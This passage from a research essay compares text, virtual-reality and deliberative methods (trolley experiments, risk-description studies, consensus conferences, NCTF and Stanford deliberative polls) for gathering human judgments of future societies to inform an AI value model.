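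Driving dilemmas offer the most useful comparison for judging futures. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues separately varied whether people saw a realistic scene or an abstract text version, and whether they used a headset or an ordinary screen. According to the review, neither change made much difference to whom people chose to save. This suggests that the footbridge gap depends partly on having to push somebody while a voice urges a decision. Someone comparing two future societies is a spectator and may be less affected by immersion than these studies imply.

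The scenes were also less lifelike than the word "immersion" suggests. The philosopher Erick Ramirez points out that Patil and colleagues' volunteers looked down on the railway from above and went through eight scenarios in quick succession, and that the surviving characters stood still while others died. Some participants may have responded as if they were playing a video game.

### When the harm seems real

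If virtual reality is valuable because it resembles life, its results should agree with choices that have real consequences. Bostyn et al. (2018, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*) brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. No mouse was shocked, but the experimenter told each student that the five would receive a painful electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation. Of those who read the description, 34% left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16% of those in the room.

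On average, the students in the room thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come, but only 12 were certain of this and most felt very uncomfortable. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that their group had already published similar comparisons in 2014 and 2015, with different victims and a different kind of harm.

Before the experiment, the students had answered ten hypothetical dilemmas. These answers predicted what people said they would do about the mice, but not what students in the room did. However, only about 30 students in the room refused to press the button, which left little variation to predict and weakens this result as evidence against hypothetical questions.

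Larger studies have since found a link between hypothetical judgments and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose between letting two volunteers receive a real but safe electric shock and giving it to a third instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, although Bostyn, who led the work, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Standing closer to the people at risk did not significantly affect the choice, which is another reason to doubt that closeness explains the virtual reality results.

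In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier, and those answers significantly predicted which bonuses they destroyed. This shows that people's hypothetical answers reflect something stable about them, but the result may not carry over to graver choices, since a lost dollar is a mild harm.

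The people in the shock study faced the same choice again after watching the first shocks. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Bostyn reports that a person's first choice did not predict their second. Both findings can hold if the share of people choosing one particular option was about 79% in each round, because two unrelated choices would then differ about 33% of the time. A value model that scored each round separately would miss why people switched, because the shocks were the same in both rounds and only the history differed. Raters would have to judge the two rounds together.

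### Being told the odds and learning them

Text and immersion also differ in how they convey risk. A written description can state that a plan has a 5% chance of disaster, but a simulation shows one outcome at a time. In studies of choices between gambles, people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who learn the odds by sampling tend to give them too little. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

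In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two ways of learning. In one of their problems, people chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth slightly more on average:

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 3.2$$

Among people who read these numbers, 36% took the gamble. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted. Of these, 88% took the gamble. The rare event was winning nothing, which seems to have strongly influenced the readers but hardly affected the samplers. Only 25 people in each group faced this problem, but a difference of 52 percentage points is too large to be chance.

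Small samples explain much of it. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or roughly seven times per button. The chance of seeing no zero in seven tries is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and the chance of seeing at most one is 58%. Most people would therefore have seen the gamble fail less often than it does.

Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in a 2018 meta-analysis of the gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points, but was about 20 when one option was certain and about 7 when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained when samples matched the true odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, likewise argue that people give rare events too little weight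 even after allowing for sampling error.

These experiments studied risky choices using buttons that revealed numbers, not immersive scenes, so they don't show whether a vivid scene leads to better judgments than a paragraph. But the arithmetic of small samples also applies to simulated futures. Suppose a plan for a town has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, and a simulator produces one possible outcome per run. A rater who watches seven runs has a 93% chance of seeing no disaster. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to watch about 300 runs, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

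Stating the odds in words solves the sampling problem, but readers again tend to overweight them. If forecasters estimate the odds and raters judge each outcome as if it were certain, as with the detailed stories in the previous section, neither problem arises. But this assumes that people care about risk only because of its possible outcomes. A rater who thinks it is wrong to gamble with a town at all could not express that.

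### Which judgment should count?

When people answer differently in text and in virtual reality, the medium that better predicts their behaviour is not necessarily the better source for a value model. The model is supposed to represent what people want, and their behaviour can fall short of that. Both Patil and colleagues and Bostyn et al. cite a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Few of them would want an AI system to learn from their real choices that other people's pain matters less than they had thought.

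One argument for text is that it gives people more time to think. Patil and colleagues' readers spent an average of 53 seconds on each description before they saw the question, whereas the animated scenes required a decision within ten seconds of starting. Readers can go back over a sentence, notice what is missing and compare two futures line by line. Text also costs much less, so a developer can test more futures, with several wordings of each. It gives the person who makes the query fewer ways to influence the answer, because a virtual scene has lighting, voices and a camera position as well as words. Stories can be persuasive too, but a developer can reduce a story to a plain report, and a virtual world has no obvious equivalent.

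The argument for immersion is that people who only read about a situation may imagine it poorly. In one footbridge experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, people who had been in virtual reality more often explained their choice by what would happen to the people involved, while readers more often mentioned consequences for themselves. The virtual scene may have drawn attention to something important that the text left in the background. The same could be true of a future in which many people are lonely. Most readers would accept the fact and move on, but a few minutes in a silent virtual block of flats might make them take it seriously.

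A defender of text can reply that attention is limited and that a virtual scene draws it towards what is visible, such as the five people shouting on the tracks. A reader may well have had in mind the rule against using a person to stop the trolley, which isn't visible in the scene. People in virtual reality may therefore have attended more to the victims and less to a principle they would defend an hour later. The footbridge results don't show which group was thinking better.

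The simplest test of which medium to trust is to give the same person the dilemmas in both text and virtual reality, show them both answers some days later, and ask which one they stand by. Patil and colleagues had participants who gave different answers in the two sessions, but asked them only how well they remembered their earlier decisions. The result would favour immersion if most such people kept the virtual answer after calm reflection and could say what the text had made them overlook. It would favour text if most said they had felt rushed in virtual reality.

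Another test would use a future that some of the raters will soon live in, such as a new housing estate. Half the future residents would read a description and half would walk through a simulation. A year later, researchers would check which group's ratings were closer to what residents reported. This would be good evidence about how it feels to live there, but weaker evidence about fairness or freedom, because residents can get used to losing either, just as patients adapt to illness and value their own health differently from the public.

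A third test requires no correct answer. Researchers would change details that ought not to matter, such as the music and weather in a scene or the phrasing of a description, and measure how much the ratings changed. A medium in which such details change people's ratings is a poor basis for a value model, however lifelike it is.

Whether text or immersion works better may depend on which feature of a future is being judged. Text can state that a policy affects nine million people for sixty years, which no scene can show. But a scene conveys what it is like to spend an afternoon in a place where machines do everything better than a paragraph does. Raters could read the description, visit the scene, and then reread the description before giving a score.

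### Walking through a generated world

Until recently, programmers had to build every virtual future. The studies above used a game engine, and each new dilemma required more work on characters, sounds and controls. Interactive world models could remove most of that work. Someone types a description, and the model generates a scene that a person can move through, producing each frame in response to their actions.

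Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates such worlds at 24 frames a second in 720p, roughly basic high-definition quality. The company says a world stays consistent for a few minutes and the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. If a visitor paints a wall, looks away and soon looks back, the paint should still be there. Users can also type in an event, such as a change of weather, while they explore. In January 2026 the company opened a version called Project Genie to some paying subscribers in the United States, with each world limited to 60 seconds.

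These worlds could already show a rater a street, a room or a public square. Their advantage over Russell's films is that a rater could try to change something. A visitor to the machine-run town who proposed moving a bus stop and got a polite refusal would immediately feel the residents' lack of say.

That scene depends on abilities that Google DeepMind listed as weak. Genie 3 had difficulty with several independent characters interacting, which a town council scene requires. It could not reproduce real places accurately, and it usually produced legible writing only when the prompt supplied the words, which rules out most notices, newspapers and ballot papers. The visitor also can't discover that the machines never reconsider their refusal if the simulated world loses track of the proposal after a minute.

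Longer sessions would not let raters experience decades of social change, which happens through births, careers, elections and habits that people slowly give up. A developer could show the same street in 2030, 2045 and 2060, but would have to decide what had changed in between, and the model generating the scenes would only draw the result. That model has learned how scenes look from one moment to the next, which is no reason to trust its predictions of how a town would govern itself. Raters would see errors in the forecast as part of the scenery, with nothing to mark them as guesses.

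Better immersion also raises an ethical problem. Ramirez and the philosopher Scott LaBarge argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is wrong to put them through a virtual version that feels real. On this principle, researchers may ask volunteers to read about a famine or a massacre, but may not put them through a convincing simulation of one. Raters would then judge the worst futures from text and the pleasant ones in virtual reality, and the value model would have to put both sets of scores on one scale.

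## Citizens judging technological futures: consensus conferences, scenario workshops and deliberative polls

In most of the cases so far, researchers or a program chose the futures and each rater judged them alone. Public bodies and universities have also brought citizens together to read about new technologies, question experts and judge the technologies as a group. In the forums described here, the largest gave citizens the least control over which futures they discussed. A panel of 14 can write its own questions, but organisers who want to compare the answers of 300 people before and after a discussion have to write the questions in advance.

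### Fourteen citizens and a topic

The Danish parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, according to Participedia, to help people make wise decisions about technology. The Board soon developed the consensus conference. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the method to an American procedure from 1977 in which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes gave the job to lay people. A conference usually runs like this:

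1. The organisers pick a controversial topic and appoint a planning committee, which is responsible for keeping the process fair and open.
2. They recruit a panel, typically of 12 to 16 people according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, and give it background material.
3. The panel spends two weekends with a facilitator, learning about the topic and writing the questions it wants answered. Panel members also choose the experts, as the Open University points out.
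4. At a public conference, the panel questions experts, interest groups and policymakers.
5. The panel writes a joint document without settling its differences by majority vote, and the Board takes the recommendations to parliament and the press.

In 1992 a Danish panel considered genetic manipulation in animal breeding. According to an essay from the Context Institute, the members attended two background briefings, spent several days hearing and cross-examining experts, and then deliberated. They said at a national press conference that it would be "entirely unacceptable" to genetically engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. Their conclusions influenced later legislation.

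The panel decided what mattered about the subject the organisers had chosen. In Andersen and Jæger's *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (1999), the citizens' role is to set the agenda. Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide to the method, lists citizens' control over subject matter and witnesses as an advantage over deliberative polls.

This panel would give a value model very little data, only the rejection of one use of a technique and the acceptance of another. The distinction between the two uses is more useful than the verdicts because it also applies to cases the panel never discussed. A goat that produces a medicine in its milk is more like the cancer treatment, and a rabbit that glows in the dark is more like the pets. A pig that grows faster is somewhere in between, and neither verdict is enough to decide that case.

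### Four ways to live in 2010

For a scenario workshop, organisers start from a problem that people already agree on and bring several written futures in which society has solved it. The Board tried this with urban ecology in 1992. Andersen and Jæger (2001), in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark*, describe four scenarios, which differed in who took the lead and in whether technology or changed habits did most of the work:

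| | Changed habits | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and communities lead | Low-rise, high-density housing | Block of flats |
| Households and the market lead | The people's solar house | The intelligent house |

Each scenario was a two-page story about a day in a family's life in 2010, followed by a short analysis of topics such as electricity use and recycling. In one story, Knud Hansen phones his kitchen on the way home and has the freezer send a ready-made eco-meal to the microwave. He often works from home, which can be lonely, and the family goes folk dancing on Wednesdays. The loneliness is the writer's prediction about home working, and a reader could easily think less of the smart kitchen because of it.

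The workshops took place in four communities and involved residents, policymakers, business representatives and experts. Each participant attended two, with 20 to 25 people at each. In the first, people met others in the same role from the other three communities, so residents talked to residents and officials to officials. In the second, all the groups from one community met. Participants went through three phases:

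- **Criticism.** They said what they liked and disliked about the scenarios, drawing on their own experience.
- **Vision.** They wrote their own picture of the future, taking whatever elements they wanted from the scenarios and adding others.
- **Realisation.** They worked out what stood in the way and wrote an action plan for energy, water and waste, saying who should do what.

The results went into a report and a national plan for urban ecology, which the organisers presented at a public conference in January 1993. The Ministry of the Environment carried out part of the plan. Nobody tracked the long-term changes in the four communities.

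Participants could discard any scenario and write a new one, which gave them more freedom than raters had in any earlier case. But all four scenarios met Denmark's official 2010 targets for saving resources and avoiding pollution, so none showed a family in a country that had missed the targets or decided that they cost too much. The organisers had also picked communities with good experience of urban ecology, so probably few participants were likely to question the targets.

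Using only futures that meet the targets makes sense for a workshop meant to produce an action plan. Andersen and Jæger say that a suitable topic is one on which people agree that local action is necessary. For a value model, it would leave a gap in coverage, because people's answers can't show how much comfort or money they would give up to meet the targets.

### Six products from a nanotechnology future

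The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 adapted the Danish consensus conference to the size of the United States. Panels at six universities, from New Hampshire to California, considered the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). Each panel met in person for a weekend, joined the other panels and experts online for nine two-hour sessions, and met again for a weekend to write its report. Each participant received $500.

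Everyone first read the same background document of about 60 pages. It included six short descriptions of future products, written by researchers at Arizona State University's Center for Nanotechnology in Society. One product was a chip that feeds information into the brain during sleep. Another was a prison without bars, whose inmates carry injected drugs that radio signals release if they cross a boundary. The drugs cause vertigo at the first boundary, sedation at the next and death at the last. The others were printed organs, bionic eyes, a home device that detects disease before symptoms appear, and a system that tracks people through their DNA in sewage.

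Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, explains how the Center made these scenes. A team collected claims from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and turned them into ten descriptions that resembled technical sales literature. They left out the social consequences so that readers would raise their own concerns. Scientists at the university then checked whether each product was technically possible and what research it would need. Few scientists agreed to take part, and most who did already knew the Center or had worked on science policy.

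A separate two-person Oversight Committee reviewed drafts of the whole document for accuracy, balance and accessibility. Its members were Ida-Elisabeth Andersen of the Danish Board, who co-wrote the account of the scenario workshops, and David Rejeski, who directed a project on emerging nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. Some roles overlapped, since Selin and the Arizona center's director, David Guston, helped to run that state's panel, and Guston also co-wrote the forum's report.

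Every scene showed a product that worked, and none showed a country that had banned brain chips or spent the research money on something else. Selin acknowledges that presenting futures as products frames them in terms of markets and consumption, which may discourage deeper reflection on identity or religion. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, a reply to Selin's paper, Von Schomberg (2011) argues that good deliberative policy also requires identifying how scientists implicitly define the social problem. For example, people could check that a bionic eye was feasible without asking why anyone saw eyesight as something to upgrade.

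The panels could still add concerns of their own. All six panels asked for effective regulation and better public information, and five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancement. Four raised health insurance, and three worried about military uses or terrorism. The six scenes don't mention insurance, military uses or terrorism, although the rest of the document covered debates about social effects.

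### What a month of discussion changed

Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, analysed questionnaires that participants completed before and after the forum. Of the 85 people who came to the first meeting, 73 answered both questionnaires. The last two columns of the table below show how much higher or lower a value model would score having each product than not having it, using the pairwise formula and counting only people who took a side.

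| Product | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | Score lead before | Score lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% → 89% | 1% → 3% | +4.5 | +3.4 |
| Bionic eyes with magnification | 32% → 29% | 14% → 36% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Information sent to the brain during sleep | 37% → 26% | 27% → 40% | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 34% → 26% | 41% → 51% | −0.2 | −0.7 |
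| Wires that link one person's brain to another's | 31% → 11% | 30% → 51% | 0.0 | −1.5 |

A model fitted to the first questionnaire would predict approval of bionic eyes, but one fitted to the second would not. Support had fallen by only three points, and most of the change came from people who had taken no side before. People also took sides on the general question of whether the benefits of enhancement outweighed the risks. The share with no opinion fell from 55% before the forum to 3% afterwards. The share who thought the benefits were greater doubled from 23% to 46%, but among people with an opinion it fell only slightly, from about 51% to 47%.

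How researchers treat undecided people can change the result. Hamlett and colleagues report that support for making medical insurers pay for most enhancements fell from 74% to 55%, while Cobb reports a fall from 40% to 38%. The figures match, apart from rounding, if Hamlett and colleagues left out everyone who was unsure. A developer would conclude from the first pair of figures that discussion turned people against insurance cover, and from the second that it made almost no difference. Counting the unsure shows that after discussion fewer people were undecided and more thought individuals should pay (32%, up from 14%).

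Participants' average score on a six-question knowledge test, which rewarded confident correct answers, also rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 12. But Cobb found that these scores explained neither people's opinions nor how much their opinions changed. The questions may have been too general, as some were about definitions. Still, the result does not directly support the usual argument for preferring the later answers, which is that people are better informed when they give them.

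Recruiters had told people that the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers, but it had no formal link to policy, as *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out. Participants ended the month feeling more able to understand politics but slightly less able to influence it. A year later, some of the researchers briefed a congressional group on the reports.

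### AI glasses, today and in ten years

James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had good information and time to discuss it. Researchers survey a representative sample, give it briefing materials with arguments for and against a list of proposals, and assign people to small groups. The groups discuss the proposals and write questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. Participants then answer the original survey again, and a control group answers both surveys without attending.

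In November 2025, Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised a poll about them with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The Lab's report (2026) gives the results for 319 Americans, and a parallel poll took place in India. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Software ran the video discussions, managing whose turn it was to speak and moving each group through the proposals. Beforehand, participants could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% did.

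They rated three proposals about when the glasses should record, first as things stand today and then for a future ten years away in which many people wear them. The table gives the share in favour:

| Proposal | Today, before → after | In ten years, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 21.8% → 16.2% |
| The glasses decide what to record but ask the wearer first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 46.9% → 40.5% |
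| The wearer controls processing and recording | 72.5% → 85.5% | 74.1% → 82.6% |

Support for glasses that record on their own barely fell today, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Nearly nine tenths of that increase matches a fall in the share of people who were undecided or in the middle. As in 2008, discussion mostly helped people form opinions and seldom reversed them.

Setting the question ten years in the future changed participants' answers little. People's wish for control may not depend on how common AI glasses are. The description may also have been too thin, since participants learned only that many people wore the glasses in this future. Some expected the technology to be good enough by then to run on its own, while others expected people to have lost some of their ability to think critically.

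The control group should help show how much of the change came from the event. But the Lab's report compares it with the participants only before the event, when the two groups had similar opinions on all but two proposals. Without the control group's later answers, we can't rule out that news coverage or answering the same survey twice contributed to the shifts, though these probably don't fully explain the largest ones.

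*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about measures in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers, so legislators had in effect written the options. The Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum a month later on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, with 503 people in the United States and India and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials, and some also appeared as experts. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent needed a person's approval before finalising an action.

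### Do the organisers settle the outcome?

Critics say that whoever frames the question largely determines the answer. *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, a study of the NCTF from the participants' side, notes that political or intellectual elites usually organise such events and often assess them too. Cobb cites the complaint that organisers choose both the participants and the topic. Many NCTF applicants were unusually interested or educated. Only 9% of the panellists were Republicans, compared with 27% of the country, although the organisers had tried to recruit more.

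The organisers had no obvious reason to want some of their results. NCTF participants turned against four of the five products in the questionnaire, even though the scenes read like advertisements. The product that lost the most support, the brain-to-brain link, had no scene of its own. Most of Meta's participants opposed the most autonomous version of a product that Meta sells. These results make it unlikely that the briefing materials simply persuaded people to approve. The materials could still have pushed people towards disapproval, and a reader of the barless prison scene might well suspect this.

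Another worry is group pressure, in which members of a minority give in because the majority has more people making its case. Cobb tested this by checking whether each of the six panels moved further in the direction it already leaned. Only one panel did so on whether benefits outweighed risks, and only one on worry. Four did on hope, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant. About 90% of participants agreed that their panel's report reflected their own preferences. The panels were small, so modest effects could have gone unnoticed, and Cobb warns that people with strong prior views might behave differently.

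These tests don't address the main criticism, though. A group can deliberate freely, resist pressure and learn a lot, and still only be able to answer the questions on the list. In the glasses poll, for example, participants repeatedly objected that the glasses would record strangers who had not agreed to it, but no proposal about recording gave those strangers a say. The Lab's account of the discussions includes the objection but gives no percentage for it. The ratings would therefore give a value model a lot of information about what wearers want, but no direct information about what the people they film want.

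Participants' satisfaction doesn't settle this either. In the glasses poll, 87% found the event valuable and 20% agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Participants can report in a survey that they objected to an argument, but they would find it much harder to notice that a proposal was missing.

A direct test of framing would randomly give half the groups the organisers' proposals and let the other half write their own, then ask everybody to rate both lists. If the two halves rated the shared items alike, framing would affect the answers less than critics fear. The groups' own lists would also show what the organisers had left out. Some organisers, such as ECAST, an American network that runs citizen forums on science, already frame the problem in a separate phase before deliberation begins. ECAST's *Public Engagement* page lists a 2025 conference session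 on "open framing".

### From reasons to scores

A consensus conference produces reasons and a scenario workshop produces plans, while fitting a value model takes many judgments that can be compared with one another. The two are far apart:

| Exercise | People | What everyone judged | Comparable judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 12–16 | Nothing separately, since they wrote one document | None |
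| Scenario workshop | 20–25 at each | Four scenarios, which they did not rank | None |
| NCTF questionnaire | 73 | Five products | About 365 |
| AI glasses poll | 319 | 27 proposals on recording and control, eight of them about the future | Up to 8,600 |
| UK health-state interviews | 1,200 | Ten states each, out of 102 | About 12,000 |

The glasses poll collected nearly as many answers as the health interviews, but it covers about a quarter as many items. If the lesson of India's health study holds here, a developer would gain more by giving different groups of participants different futures to judge than by asking all 319 the same 27 questions. Pollsters have a reason not to do this, because it would make the percentages less precise.

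Deliberated judgments are also expensive. The NCTF paid its 73 participants $36,500, or $100 for each of their 365 judgments of a product, while members of the public rated GPT-4's stories for 50 cents each. The NCTF's payments covered much more than the judgments, including the reports, but at $100 each, tens of thousands of judgments would cost millions of dollars.

Small panels could instead find the futures and distinctions that matter, which they are good at, and leave the judging to a larger sample. In the glasses poll, for example, a panel might have noticed the missing bystanders in time to add a proposal about them. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a process with some of this structure. Members of the public discussed an issue online, software looked for points on which different groups agreed, and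 GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote. A developer could use the resulting policy as a rule or as a standard for judging an AI system's answers.

Earlier, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and to propose their own. Anthropic then trained a chatbot on the rules that won broad support. Unlike participants in the glasses poll, these people could add to the list, but they were choosing principles for conversations rather than comparing futures.

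In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind went further towards a value model with a system called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse. A reward model, trained on how people had judged earlier statements, predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Because people judge several statements on the same question, the discussion also produces comparable judgments. But the reward model learns which wording a person will accept as a summary of the group's view, and people may accept a statement because it is tactful.

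Anyone using these methods would also have to decide whose judgments to average. In the glasses poll, urban, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals before the discussions and two afterwards. Education groups differed significantly on one proposal before and seven afterwards, although some of these groups were very small. A value model fitted to the later answers would therefore hide less disagreement between urban, suburban and rural people, and more between people with different levels of education, than one fitted to the earlier answers.

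### Whom people want to decide

The glasses poll also asked who should set the rules. People rated each option separately, so the columns add up to more than 100%. These are the shares in favour after the discussions:

| Who should decide how people use AI glasses | In public, today | In public, once they are common | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, guided by social norms | 67.9% | 66.3% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
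| The workplace or school | not asked | not asked | 80.4% | not asked |
| Governments | 38.9% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 20.4% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 19.6% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 24.3% | 26.2% | 17.4% | 45.4% |

People wanted individuals to decide in most settings, and the institution to decide at work and school. They had little enthusiasm for companies, which fits the NCTF, where only 13% had at least a fair amount of confidence in business to protect the public from nanotechnology's risks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, based on an international survey, reports that about a third of participants in Asia generally trust AI companies, a higher share than elsewhere. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% want a person to step in when it makes a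 mistake.

The AI assistant proposal in the table is the closest any of these forums came to asking about the machine-run town. About two thirds of participants opposed letting the assistant decide in public places. This fits V₂, the value function that counts having a say, but it also fits a value function that counts only contentment, because participants weren't told how well the assistant would decide and may have expected it to decide badly. To separate the two explanations, the poll would have needed another proposal, in which the assistant's rules leave everyone as satisfied as rules they chose themselves would.
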